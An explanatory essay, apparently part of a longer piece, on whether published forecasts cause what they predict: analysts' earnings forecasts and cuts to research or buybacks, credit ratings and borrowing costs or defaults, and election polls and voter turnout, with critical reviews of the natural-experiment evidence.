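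The companies that change their decisions to meet forecasts may also differ from the rest. In Terry's economic model, companies with better prospects have larger research budgets, so they can more easily find something to cut. They are therefore overrepresented just above the forecast, and their profits stay higher afterwards. Anyone who compared companies just above and just below the forecast a few years later might conclude that cutting research had done no harm. The pay gap may likewise reflect the companies' better prospects as well as a reward for meeting the forecast.

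The pattern is still good evidence that some managers respond to forecasts. A company that happens to spend less on research will report higher profits, but that alone should make research growth change gradually with profits, rather than drop suddenly at the exact number analysts have published.

However, the size of the drop is a poor guide to the total effect. In Terry's model, when managers are less sure of their profits, more of them cut research as a precaution. Some still miss the forecast, so the drop in research between firms that just miss and firms that just meet it shrinks, even though the harm to economic growth increases.

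### The cost to growth

Terry used the model to estimate that harm. The model assumes that managers enjoy running large research programmes and would spend too much on them if left alone. Boards restrain them by penalising missed forecasts, which raises the average company's value by about 1%. But one company's research also benefits others, so cutting it slows the whole economy.

Without the penalties, the US economy would grow by an estimated 2.05% a year instead of 2%, making output about 0.25% higher after five years. The estimated gain in annual growth ranges from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points across different versions of the model, and was 0.1 in an earlier draft, Terry (2017).

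The estimate depends on the model's accuracy, since nobody has observed an economy without this pressure. It also doesn't show what would happen if analysts stopped publishing forecasts. Managers might instead aim for the previous year's earnings, a target the executives in the survey considered just as important.

### Buying back shares

A company can also raise its earnings per share by reducing the number of shares. *The real effects of share repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2016) found that companies bought back shares to meet forecasts and then reduced investment and employment.

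Almeida and colleagues illustrate the method with a company that has a billion shares and is about to earn $2.99 billion, when analysts expect $3.00 a share. It spends $600 million to buy 10 million of its shares at $60 each, and loses $5.25 million in interest on that money after tax. Its earnings per share are now

$2,984.75 million / 990 million = $3.01.

Those two cents cost the company 1% of its market value, more than four times what companies in the study spent on buybacks in an average quarter.

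Companies can use buybacks to choose which side of the forecast they land on, so Almeida and colleagues calculated what each company's earnings per share would have been without the buyback. By this measure, the company in the example narrowly missed the forecast, even though its reported earnings met it. Using US data from 1988 to 2010, the researchers compared companies that would have narrowly missed the forecast without a buyback with those that would have just beaten it.

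About 3.5% of companies just below this line made a buyback large enough to add a cent to earnings per share, compared with about 1.5% of those just above it. With further controls, the difference was 5 to 10 percentage points among the companies closest to the line. The table shows how spending and employment changed over the next year at companies just below the line, relative to those just above it.

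| Outcome | Change, as a share of the sample average |
|---|---|
| Capital spending | −10% |
| Research spending | −3% |
| Employees | −5% |

The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The cuts were concentrated among companies that mentioned earnings per share in the documents they send shareholders before votes, and among those that could easily afford a buyback. Companies with less reason or less money to buy back shares showed little or no effect, which makes it less likely that some other change at the line caused the cuts.

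Some of the estimates still look too large for buybacks alone to explain. At most 10% of the companies just below the line made an extra buyback because of the forecast. If those buybacks alone caused the 5% fall in employment, each of these companies would have had to lose at least half its staff (5% / 0.10). Smaller buybacks may have contributed, but companies facing a narrow miss probably cut jobs for other reasons too.

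Companies could also use other means, such as accounting adjustments, to control which side of the forecast they landed on. A company that had already adjusted its accounts to reach $3.00 would count as meeting the forecast even without a buyback. Almeida and colleagues controlled for several measures of accounting adjustments, and the results held.

Investors rewarded companies that used a buyback to beat analysts' forecasts about as much as those that beat them without one. On average, the buybacks did not harm later operating performance. But in *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* (2026), Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues used census data on individual plants and found that the incentive to make such buybacks lowered productivity.

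This does not mean that buybacks in general reduce investment. Marginal Revolution's *Share repurchases do not discourage investment* (2025) quotes a study that compared companies that bought back shares with others that had similar growth opportunities, and found no such effect. Both results could be true, since many companies buy back shares just because they have more cash than they can use.

### When analysts leave

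When brokerages merge, some companies lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to their own prospects, so researchers can test analysts' influence without relying on which companies land near the forecast. Irani and Oesch (2016), in *Analyst Coverage and Real Earnings Management*, found that companies that lost an analyst made less use of real business decisions, and more use of accounting, to manipulate their reported earnings.

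A 2013 draft by Irani and Oesch covers 13 brokerage mergers and 1,266 affected companies. To detect real manipulation, they estimated normal spending on research, advertising and overheads for a company with given sales in each industry and year. They treated unusually low spending as a sign of manipulation. They did the same with unusually high production costs, because making more goods than needed can lower the reported cost of each one sold. Companies can have innocent reasons for unusual spending, but those reasons shouldn't become less common when two brokerages merge.

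The fall in real manipulation has a t-statistic of 4.4, which passes the stricter threshold for a natural experiment that has already been used for 20 findings. The effects were strongest at companies that started with fewer analysts, and disappeared when the researchers moved the merger dates a year earlier or later.

Irani and Oesch argue that analysts pressure managers to meet forecasts but also make accounting tricks riskier, so managers followed by many analysts prefer real cuts, which are harder to detect. Their study supports the idea that analysts cause real cuts but, like other merger studies, it doesn't isolate the effect of the forecasts themselves.

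Other studies of mergers give mixed evidence. Derrien and Kecskés found that companies spent less on research after losing an analyst. Irani and Oesch measured spending on research, advertising and overheads together, so the other two may have risen while research fell.

Shore found that earnings followed the forecast only through accounting. This suggests that companies made few real cuts, but the estimates for research and buybacks were too imprecise to rule them out. Shore also found that earnings responded about as strongly to lower forecasts as to higher ones. If managers cared only about avoiding a narrow miss, those two responses should have differed more.

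### Talking forecasts down

Managers often give analysts *guidance* about what earnings to expect. A manager who expects $2.99 when the consensus is $3.00 can hint that analysts are too optimistic. If they lower their forecasts to $2.98, the company beats the consensus without earning more. In this case, the expected outcome changed the forecast. The forecast is accurate because analysts learned what the manager already knew, not because it influenced earnings.

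Guidance can therefore produce bunching even if no company changes its earnings, but it is unlikely to explain all of Terry's results. Terry compared earnings for the year with forecasts from the start of that year, which managers couldn't lower later. Guidance also doesn't explain why research growth drops at the point where earnings meet the forecast, since a manager who has used guidance to lower the forecast has less need to cut spending.

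When Almeida and colleagues controlled for guidance, their estimates became smaller, though they attribute this to the shorter period covered by their guidance data. Shore's estimates avoid the problem because the mergers changed the consensus without any hint from the company.

Managers may still respond to the loss of an analyst by trying to shape the remaining forecasts. Irani and Oesch cite a study in which companies that lost an analyst issued more public guidance. Guidance can also add to the pressure on managers. Graham and colleagues point out that if managers miss a forecast they guided analysts towards, investors may conclude that they can't predict their own business. So a manager who has talked analysts down to $2.98 has even more reason to cut research if earnings are heading for $2.97.

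## Do credit ratings cause the borrowing costs and defaults they predict?

A credit rating is a forecast of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's, one of the three largest rating agencies, uses a scale from Aaa for the safest borrowers to C, and each step on the scale is called a *notch*. If low-rated companies default more often, the agency may have judged them correctly, or its ratings may have helped cause the defaults, as an auditor's warning of bankruptcy might help cause a bankruptcy.

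A low rating can make borrowing more expensive in several ways. Investors may believe the rating and demand more interest. Regulations may stop some investors from holding low-rated bonds. A loan contract may contain a *rating trigger*, a clause that takes effect when an agency downgrades the borrower and may, for example, raise the interest rate. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of companies reported having rating triggers. Companies that rely on short-term loans face a similar risk even without triggers, because they must keep replacing old loans with new ones at rates that depend on their current rating.

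### Two accurate ratings

In *Feedback effects of credit ratings*, Manso (2013) models what happens when these higher costs affect the chance of default. A company's owners keep paying its lenders until defaulting is worth more to them. A lower rating increases the interest they owe, so they default sooner. The rating agency wants only to be accurate, so it has to lower the rating if the owners will default sooner.

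Suppose an agency gives 100 similar companies the same rating, either "strong", meaning that fewer than 5% of them will default within a year, or "weak", meaning that 5% or more will.

| Rating given to all 100 companies | Interest rate they pay | Defaults within a year | Was the rating accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 2 | Yes |
| Weak | 8% | 15 | Yes |

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one forecast can come true when published. In this example two forecasts can, and the agency's record would look perfect whichever one it published, even though its choice decides whether 13 companies fail.

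Manso calls the two outcomes "soft" and "tough". In a numerical example from a 2011 draft, Manso assumed that bankruptcy destroys 20% of a company's value and found that expected bankruptcy losses were about 10% of the company's value in the tough outcome and close to zero in the soft one. A small shock, such as a slight rise in interest rates, can make the soft outcome impossible. A highly rated company may then immediately default or be downgraded several notches, even though little about its business has changed.

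The model has only one outcome, rather than two, if the company's interest payments are fixed, because the rating then has no effect on the company. It also has only one in a version with rating triggers where cash flow drifts at random instead of tending to return to a normal level.

Rating agencies have struggled with this circularity. Just after Enron collapsed in 2001, Standard & Poor's (S&P) explained why it usually ignored triggers: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". In 2002, Moody's decided to test whether companies could survive if their triggers went off. In Manso's model, such tests can lead the agency to choose the tough outcome. The companies in the table would look unsafe in a test that assumed an interest rate of 8%, so the agency might rate them weak, even though a strong rating would be just as accurate.

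### Moody's adds numbers to its letters

The model assumes that ratings affect what borrowers pay. Researchers usually measure that cost with a bond's *yield*, the annual return to an investor who buys it at today's price. The yield rises when the price falls, and it approximates what the borrower would pay on new debt. Rating agencies, like share analysts, often downgrade after bad news, so researchers have looked for ratings that changed for some other reason.

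On 26 April 1982, Moody's divided its broad grades into finer ones, so a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3. It changed all the ratings at once, without warning or any change in the companies' risks. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that when a company's new rating was better than investors had expected, its bonds gained value and its shares lost value. When the rating was worse than expected, the opposite happened. The total value of the company did not change.

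We would expect this if investors had revised their view of the company's risk. Lenders prefer a safe company because it is more likely to repay them. Shareholders have more to gain from risk, since they keep the profits if things go well and can lose only what they invested.

Tang (2009), in *Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access*, compared companies whose ratings improved when Moody's revised its ratings with companies whose ratings got worse. Borrowing costs fell more for the companies with better ratings, which went on to issue more debt and invest more. But Moody's may have given better ratings to companies with better prospects, which would have invested more anyway. This objection is weaker for bond prices, because they had no other reason to move in line with the new ratings when Moody's published them. Even if the new ratings revealed something true about the companies,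 publishing them still changed what the companies paid to borrow.

### A change of scale

Moody's long rated US municipal borrowers, such as towns, counties and school districts, on a separate scale that measured how likely they were to need a rescue from a higher level of government. In April and May 2010, it moved them to the global scale it used for companies and countries, which measures expected losses. This raised ratings by up to three notches on bonds worth over $2.2 trillion, and *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* counts more than 18,000 upgraded borrowers. Moody's said the upgraded borrowers' finances were no better than before. It left other municipal ratings unchanged because they already matched the global scale.

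*The Economic Effects of Public Financing* (Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira, 2017) used difference-in-differences to compare places that Moody's upgraded with places that it did not. S&P's ratings served as a placebo test because S&P had only one scale. If the upgraded places had been getting safer, S&P should have raised their ratings too, but its ratings of the two groups did not diverge. Jobs and incomes had also followed similar trends in both groups for two years before the upgrades.

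The table shows estimates from a 2015 draft by Adelino and colleagues.

| Outcome | Change in upgraded places relative to others | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Value of new bonds | +22% | Three years after, compared with three years before |
| Yield on new bonds | −0.4 percentage points | Three years after, compared with three years before |
| Local government jobs | +6% | Year of the upgrade |
| Private jobs | +3% | Year of the upgrade |
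| Total wages and salaries | +10% | Year of the upgrade |

The extra private jobs were in shops, restaurants, hotels, schools and health care, which depend on local customers or public money. Manufacturing did not gain jobs. This fits the explanation that local governments borrowed more and spent the money locally. The published article estimates that each extra dollar of spending raised local income by $1.90.

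The 10% rise in wages is hard to believe. Private jobs rose only 3% and government jobs 6%, so average pay per worker would have had to rise by more than 6% in a single year. The estimates for bonds are more convincing because they involve fewer steps between the rating and the outcome.

Why investors reacted is less clear. *Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* points out that Moody's had discussed the change as early as 2002 and had published in advance its method for converting most ratings. Investors could have worked out many of the new ratings themselves, so they may have been responding to the label. Benson and Marks (2022), in *The interest cost of split-rated municipal bonds before and after Moody's recalibration*, argue that the change helped investors by making ratings from Moody's and S&P easier to compare.

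Regulation is another possible reason, since banks and insurers can hold less capital against highly rated bonds. But Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, found that the 2010 upgrades mattered to investors and borrowers even apart from regulation. Evidence from 1909, before any regulation referred to ratings, supports this finding. That year John Moody published the first ratings of railroad bonds, based largely on public information. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that yields rose on bonds he rated lower than their prices implied.

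Ratings can also affect borrowing costs through regulation. Manso cites a study by Kisgen and Strahan of US regulators' decision to recognise ratings from a smaller agency, Dominion. After the decision, yields fell for companies that Dominion had rated higher than other recognised agencies had. The change was in the legal status of Dominion's ratings, which suggests that regulation caused the fall.

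### Companies downgraded with their country

Agencies rarely rate a company above its government. This *sovereign ceiling* was stricter until 1997, but *Sovereign ceilings 'lite'* (2014) found that it still limited companies' ratings between 1995 and 2009, though not absolutely. When an agency downgrades a government, it therefore tends to downgrade companies at the ceiling too, even if their businesses are no weaker.

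Suppose a country's credit rating falls from A1 to A3. A company rated A1 is likely to be downgraded too, while a similar company rated Baa1, one notch below A3, can keep its rating. Both companies face the same troubled economy, and the first had the better rating to begin with. If the first company cuts investment more, the downgrade is a likely reason.

Almeida, Cunha and colleagues (2017) used the ceiling in this way in *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* and found that companies at the ceiling faced higher borrowing costs, borrowed less and cut investment after their country was downgraded. The main worry is that these companies may depend more on the government, for example through public contracts, and so suffer more when it runs short of money.

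A related study of banks helps rule out another explanation, that customers in a weak economy want fewer loans. Adelino and Ferreira (2014) found that banks at the ceiling cut lending and raised loan rates more than similar banks below it. The banks at the ceiling also cut lending to foreign borrowers, whose demand should depend much less on the economy of the bank's own country.

Evidence from a change in S&P's rating criteria also suggests that ratings affect borrowing costs. *Managing for Ratings* studied 31 companies that S&P upgraded because of the change. Compared with similar companies, they borrowed more, paid less to borrow and invested more, although the sample is small.

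### The French downgrade that never happened

On Thursday, 10 November 2011, at 3:57 p.m. Paris time, S&P emailed about 468 subscribers an alert headed "France (Republic of) (Unsolicited Ratings): DOWNGRADE". France still had S&P's top rating, AAA. S&P corrected the mistake at 5:40 p.m.

ESMA's *Decision of the Board of Supervisors* (2014), a ruling by the EU's financial markets regulator, explains how this happened. S&P kept its assessments of countries' banking systems in the same database as its credit ratings, and the software treated them as ratings. When staff tried to correct the assessment displayed for France, the system sent the alert. The timing was therefore unrelated to that day's news about French debt, which makes the alert a promising natural experiment.

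Bloomberg News reported that the yield on 10-year French bonds rose by as much as 0.28 percentage points, to 3.48%. This rise is measured from the previous day's 3.20%, and yields were already rising before the alert, according to Reuters' *France shocked by S&P downgrade error* (2011). The Los Angeles Times' *Eurozone debt jitters creeping into French bonds* (2011) reported that French yields had also risen by 0.1 points on Wednesday, while German yields fell.

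The alert may have caused only part of the 0.28-point rise, because there was other bad news on Thursday. Official figures showed a slump in French industrial production, and the European Commission cut its growth forecasts for the eurozone. Earlier in the day, the head of a smaller agency, Egan-Jones, had said that it might downgrade France. Austrian and Belgian bonds also reached record yield gaps with German bonds. Daily figures can't show how much of the rise the alert caused.

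The euro's movement is clearer evidence because the currency kept trading after the correction. It slipped to $1.355 after the alert, and Reuters reported that it rose when S&P withdrew the message. By mid-afternoon in New York it was at $1.3602, about 0.4% above its low.

French yields took longer to recover. On Friday morning they were still just under 3.5%, according to the BBC's *France squeezed by markets*, and they closed that day at 3.37%. Other news may have caused most of the rise. Investors may also have suspected that S&P was preparing a real downgrade. CBS News' *Sacre bleu! S&P accidentally downgrades France* quotes an analyst who expected many people to think there was "no smoke without fire". If investors did think that, the alert moved yields partly because they treated the mistake as information.

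Minute-by-minute prices would help separate the alert's effect from that of earlier news. Researchers could also compare French bonds with Belgian and Austrian ones, but the alert may have frightened investors in those bonds too. If it did, subtracting the change in Belgian and Austrian yields would remove part of the alert's effect from the estimate.

A real downgrade that investors already expect can have less effect than a false one. When S&P later downgraded France outside its usual schedule, the French 10-year bond yield rose by only 0.03 percentage points, according to Oninvest's *French bond yields rose after an unscheduled downgrade by S&P*.

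Even the full rise of 0.28 percentage points would not have brought France close to default. According to the BBC report, France had to finance €281 billion of maturing debt and interest in 2012. Borrowing all of it at the higher rate would have cost about €0.8 billion more a year.

### From higher costs to default

These studies measured prices, borrowing, investment and jobs. They show that ratings can change what borrowers pay and how much they invest, but they did not count the defaults that ratings caused or prevented.

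A better rating could lower a borrower's interest rate but raise its risk of default. Suppose a town would have issued $100 million of bonds at 2.8%, the average yield in the 2015 draft by Adelino and colleagues, and paid $2.8 million a year in interest. If an upgrade leads it to issue $122 million at 2.4% instead, it pays about $2.9 million a year and owes $22 million more. A better rating may therefore make a borrower safer at first and riskier later, much as the IMF's optimistic forecasts seem to lead to borrowing that ends in a slump. Companies that borrow less after a downgrade may also end up safer.

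Defaults among highly rated borrowers are also too rare for most natural experiments to detect a change. If a lower rating doubled the yearly default rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula implies that researchers would need about 11,500 borrowers in each group to have even a 50% chance of detecting the increase. The municipal upgrades of 2010 might be numerous enough, but the 31 companies that S&P upgraded are far too few.

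The 1982 change provides indirect evidence about whether ratings affect defaults. If investors had expected better ratings to prevent costly bankruptcies, the total value of the companies that received them should have risen, but Kliger and Sarig found that it did not. Moving from A2 to A1 is a small change, though, so the result is weak evidence about companies that a downgrade could push into default.

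Researchers can study such companies more directly in laboratory experiments. In *Credit ratings and investments*, Bayona, Peia and Vlahu found that when a company's success depended on how many people invested in it, ratings worked mainly by changing what participants expected other investors to do. Generous ratings tended to improve the outcome by encouraging people to invest together. However, as in other laboratory markets, the researchers had built the feedback from investment to success into the experiment.

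Ratings are most likely to cause defaults at companies with rating triggers. Enron had several triggers when it collapsed, but it had also committed fraud, so its failure doesn't show what effect the triggers had. Comparing downgraded companies with and without triggers could also mislead. Manso cites a study by Kraft which found that agencies are reluctant to downgrade companies with triggers, so those they do downgrade may be in worse financial shape than other downgraded companies.

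Differences between loan contracts could provide a better test. When two agencies rate a company differently, some contracts set the interest rate by the higher rating and others by the lower one. In a sample of 50 loan contracts that Manso cites, 22 used the higher rating, 20 the lower and 8 an average. Researchers could compare companies that have the same pair of ratings but different clauses. If companies whose contracts used the lower rating defaulted more often, the extra interest would be a likely cause, unless lenders had imposed that clause on companies they already considered riskier.

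## Do election polls and exit polls change how people vote?

The people who read election polls also decide the election. An opinion poll asks people how they intend to vote, and an *exit poll* asks people leaving polling stations how they have just voted. Neither is strictly a forecast, but the public tends to read both as forecasts.

Voters might switch to the side that is ahead (a *bandwagon effect*), because they like backing a winner or take its popularity as a sign of quality. Or they might switch to the side that is behind (an *underdog effect*). In a race with more than two candidates, supporters of a hopeless candidate may switch to one who can win. *As (percepções de) pesquisas eleitorais afetam o voto?* (Castro Cornejo, 2022), a study of Mexico, notes that people with strong party ties are less likely to do this, because they lose more by deserting their party.

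A poll can also affect who bothers to vote. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, use a standard model in which a person votes if

P × B + D > C.

In one model of turnout, a person votes if PB + D is greater than C, where P is their perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if their side wins, D is their sense of duty and C is the trouble of voting. If a poll shows a landslide, P falls towards zero, and only people whose sense of duty outweighs the trouble still vote. If it shows a close race, P rises.

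These reactions can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would vote if there were no poll, 550 for candidate A and 450 for B. A poll then shows A ahead. Twenty of B's supporters switch to A, 20 of A's supporters stay home because they think A is safe, and 20 people who hadn't planned to vote turn out for B. The poll has changed what 60 people do, but A still gets 550 votes and B still gets 450.

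### Voting after the result is known

French television channels announce an estimate of the presidential result at 8 p.m. on election Sunday, based on exit polls and early counts. In the second round of the 1981 election, the estimate gave the winner 51.7% of the vote, and the final count was 51.76%. At 8 p.m. in Paris it was early afternoon in the French Caribbean and morning in French Polynesia, so people there could vote after learning who had won.

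A reform that took effect in 2005 moved voting in these western territories to Saturday. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compared the western territories with French territories further east, such as New Caledonia, which had always voted before the mainland result came out.

| Territories | Average turnout, 2002 | Average turnout, 2007 | Change (points) |
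|---|---|---|---|
| Western (could know the result in 2002 but not in 2007) | 46% | 65% | +19 |
| Eastern (did not know it in either year) | 55% | 64% | +9 |

These rounded figures give a difference-in-differences of 10 points. Morton and colleagues estimated 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 19. When they added mainland France and earlier elections, their estimates ranged from 6 to 18 points. Caribbean voters could still vote in the morning without knowing the result, so the effect on people who did know it may have been larger.

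The comparison uses only five western and four eastern territories, so an unusual election could distort it. In 2002, a candidate from French Guiana ran in the first round, which probably raised turnout there before the reform and made the estimate too low. The far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen also unexpectedly reached the second round that year. Leaving out the first round of 2002 gives an estimate of 9 points, which is significant only at the 10% level.

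The reform also moved voting to Saturday, which some people may find more convenient. Parliamentary elections provide a placebo test for this and other local changes, because the mainland result doesn't decide who will represent Martinique. Morton and colleagues found no significant rise in turnout in those elections, but their main estimate was a rise of 4 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The test therefore can't rule out a change as large as the one they attribute to exit polls.

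Morton and colleagues also looked for a bandwagon effect by comparing the winner's lead in the western territories with their lead on the mainland. Before the reform, each extra point of mainland lead was associated with an extra 1.2 points in the west, but afterwards it was associated with about 4 points less. They conclude that western voters had been following the announced winner, either by switching sides or because the winner's supporters were keener to vote.

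This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on turnout. The second figure comes from only four rounds of voting, in which the mainland lead varied between 1.5 and 6.1 points. Nicolas Sarkozy, from the right, had the larger leads in 2007, and François Hollande, from the left, had the smaller ones in 2012. If voters in the western territories liked Hollande better, the same pattern would appear without any bandwagon effect.

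Morton and colleagues cite a more convincing comparison by Meredith and Malhotra. California makes some small precincts vote entirely by mail, so more people there vote early. In the 2008 presidential primary, candidates who had already withdrawn got a larger share of the vote in those precincts than in others. Barack Obama, then the front-runner, got a smaller share. Late information seems to have led some voters to abandon candidates who could no longer win.

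### The early call of 1980

At about 8:15 p.m. Eastern time on election day in 1980, NBC projected that Ronald Reagan had beaten Jimmy Carter. Polling places on the West Coast stayed open until 11 p.m. Eastern time. Democrats complained that the projection had kept their voters at home and lost the party seats in Congress.

A University of Michigan survey of about 1,800 people seemed to support them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did TV change Election '80?* reported the results for people who had not voted by 6 p.m. Eastern time. In the West, 64% of those who heard the projections or Carter's concession went on to vote, compared with 84% of those who heard neither. In the East, the figures were 33% and 60%.

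The eastern figures are a reason for doubt. The easterners in this comparison had two hours left to vote, so their polls apparently closed at about 8 p.m., before NBC's projection. Some may have reacted to earlier hints, since Time's *Like a Suburban Swimming Pool* reports that at 7 p.m. NBC's John Chancellor predicted a "very substantial" Reagan victory. But people who spend the evening watching television are more likely to hear the news and less likely to be out voting, which would produce a gap even if the news had no influence.

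Delli Carpini (*Scooping the Voters?*, 1984) avoided this problem by using vote counts from the 435 congressional districts. For each district, he calculated how far the 1980 vote differed from the average of the four presidential elections from 1968 to 1980. The table shows these differences in percentage points of registered voters.

| Outcome in the presidential race | Polls already closed (245 districts) | Polls still open (190 districts) | Difference |
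|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout | −2.1 | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Vote for Carter | −0.7 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Vote for Reagan | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Vote for other candidates | +0.1 | +2.1 | +2.0 |

Carter's vote fell most on the West Coast, where the polls stayed open longest. Some of his supporters may have stayed home, and others may have switched to the independent John Anderson, once they knew Carter had lost. Delli Carpini admits that Anderson may just have been more popular in those districts. He also can't separate the effect of the projection from that of Carter's concession, which came before the western polls closed.

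The figures for districts outside the West Coast suggest that regional differences explain part of the gap. Carter's vote fell 2.2 points more in districts where polls were still open than in districts where voting had ended, but most of the open polls closed by 9 p.m., within about 45 minutes of the projection. If 5% of registered voters would normally vote in those 45 minutes, and two in five of them would choose Carter, those Carter voters would make up only 2% of registered voters. Losing all of their votes would not be enough to explain the 2.2-point difference.

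Other researchers' estimates for 1980 ranged from no effect to a fall in turnout of 6% to 12%. A 1986 review by Seymour Sudman, quoted in *Does Calling Count?* (Hendler, 2008), concluded that turnout may have dropped by 1% to 5% where polls closed much later than 8 p.m. Eastern time, and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate.

The effect was probably larger in France partly because the presidential race is the only contest on the ballot there. Americans who knew that Reagan had won could still help choose a senator or representative. By Delli Carpini's more detailed estimates, the projection's effect was larger than the winning margin in five congressional races. The true number may be lower if regional differences inflated those estimates.

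### What bans on polls can show

Many countries restrict when polls can be published. *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that Italy bans publication for the last 15 days before a vote and Switzerland for the last 10, while Australia and the United States have no ban. In a survey of 66 countries cited by Morton and colleagues, 59 allowed exit polls, but 41 of those banned publishing the results until voting had ended.

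Comparing turnout in countries with and without bans on publishing polls would reveal little about the influence of polls, because governments don't adopt bans at random. A country might introduce one after a bitter election, for instance, and a bitter election can itself affect turnout. Comparing turnout in a single country before and after it changes its law has a similar weakness, because other things may change at the same time. France shortened its ban from a week to two days in 2002, the same year that it cut the president's term from seven years to five and Jean-Marie Le Pen reached the second round.

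The length of the ban also matters, because a two-week ban removes more information than a two-day ban. Daily Research News Online's *Bans on Pre-election Polls* (2003) lists nine countries that lengthened their bans between 1996 and 2002. But even a long ban doesn't make voters forget the polls they have already seen, so it can show at most what happens without the *latest* polls.

People also evade bans on publishing polls, which makes it harder to compare turnout with and without a ban. In 2009, someone leaked German exit polls on Twitter before voting ended, despite fines of up to €50,000. Belgian and Swiss news sites publish early French estimates that French media are not allowed to publish. If many people read leaked polls, turnout with a ban will look much like turnout without one, even if polls have a large influence.

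Researchers can sometimes learn more from media evading a ban on publishing exit polls than from the ban itself. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* studies the second round of that year's presidential election, when foreign media published exit polls at an unusual time and with unusual confidence. The study compares turnout at different times of day with the first round and with earlier elections, and finds that it fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after publication. The comparison accounts for the hours when fewer people always vote. It would still be misleading if people who opposed both finalists and were unsure whether to vote tended to decide late in the day.

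Exit polls can also affect people before anyone publishes them. *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout*, a theoretical paper, points out that expecting an exit poll changes people's reasons for voting early or late. Some may wait to see whether the race is close. So the change in turnout after publication doesn't capture the whole effect of allowing exit polls.

### Closer polls in Swiss referendums

The Swiss ban has helped researchers by making the timing of polls predictable. Pollsters usually publish their last national poll 11 days before a referendum, just before the ban starts. Most people in Geneva vote by post over several weeks, and the canton counts the ballots that arrive each day. Bursztyn and colleagues used these counts to study 52 voting days between 2001 and 2019.

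The researchers tested whether turnout rose more after close polls than after lopsided ones. On average, the polls showed one side leading by about 62% to 38%. When the trailing side's support was one standard deviation higher (about 7.7 points), an extra 0.4% of the people who had not yet voted did so on each of the next three days, or about 1.2 percentage points in total.

Turnout before the poll's release was no higher for referendums that later had close polls, so the tendency of important issues to produce both close polls and high turnout doesn't explain the result. Political advertising increased after close polls, but only from the third day, too late to cause the first rise in turnout. It is less certain that the polls brought in new voters rather than prompting people to post their ballots sooner, because the total effect up to voting day is positive but significant only at the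 10% level.

The Geneva results compare one poll with another. To compare having polls with having none, Bursztyn and colleagues used the introduction of regular national polls in 1998. They suggest that before then, people guessed how close a vote would be by talking to friends and neighbours. Those guesses would be reliable in towns where the local vote tended to be close when the national vote was, but not in other towns. The table shows how much higher turnout was when the national result was one standard deviation closer.

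| Type of municipality | Before national polls (points) | With national polls (points) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the country | 1.70 | 2.55 | +0.85 |
| Unlike the country | 0.72 | 2.70 | +1.98 |

The link between closeness and turnout grew by 1.1 points more in the unusual towns, where polls gave people more new information. This supports the idea that polls affect turnout by changing beliefs about how close the race is. It doesn't show that polls raise turnout overall, since a poll showing a lopsided race may keep people at home.

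Bursztyn and colleagues also report an underdog effect. They used past party votes to estimate each town's support for the side trailing in the polls. When a referendum's poll was one standard deviation closer than average, a town with 20 points more support for the trailing side had turnout about 0.5 points higher, and that side's vote share there was about 9 points higher.

About 7.8 of those 9 points have nothing to do with polls. They appear even when the poll is of average closeness, because people tend to vote as their party recommends. Only 1.3 points are associated with the closer poll, as are about 0.25 points of the higher turnout. If turnout is normally 45%, an extra 0.25 points made up entirely of the trailing side's supporters would raise its share by only about 0.3 points. For polls to explain the rest of the 1.3 points, other voters would have to switch sides or stay at home.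 Alternatively, people may follow their parties more closely on divisive issues, whatever the polls show.

Bursztyn and colleagues use these estimates to calculate that three referendums, on two proposals against immigration and one pension reform, would have had different results if the polls had shown an average gap instead of a close race. Unlike the Geneva results, this calculation doesn't use the day of the poll's release to separate the poll's influence from that of the issue itself.

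### Why field experiments found so little

Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, randomly assigned American voters to see polls that suggested either a close race or a clear lead. The voters changed their beliefs about how close the election would be, but those who expected a closer race were no more likely to vote. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for governor also found little link between the polls people received and whether they voted.

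One possible reason is that the difference in beliefs didn't last until election day. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, both groups could read other polls in the meantime, which would have brought their beliefs closer together, as economic news did in Roth and Wohlfart's experiment. Gerber and colleagues say that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed beliefs.

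Suppose turnout rises by 0.16 percentage points for each point closer that people expect the result to be, which is roughly the Geneva estimate if voters fully believe the polls. If the two groups in an experiment expect margins that differ by only one point on election day, their turnout should differ by 0.16 points. With turnout of about 50%, Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula implies that researchers would need about 750,000 people in each group to have even a 50% chance of detecting that difference. A smaller experiment could therefore find no significant effect even if published polls do change turnout.

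The way people receive the information may matter too. Westwood and colleagues cite experiments in which telephone calls about a close race raised turnout among the people reached, while postcards did not, perhaps because many went unread. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, found that messages about closeness did raise turnout. They argue that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a different appeal to vote, so the results combined the effect of believing the race was close with the effect of the wording.

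A published poll also reaches everyone at once. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that Swiss voters were calculating their chance of deciding a national referendum. People may instead vote because they expect friends to ask about it afterwards, and friends are more likely to ask about a close vote that everyone has been following. A poll delivered privately wouldn't make friends more likely to ask.

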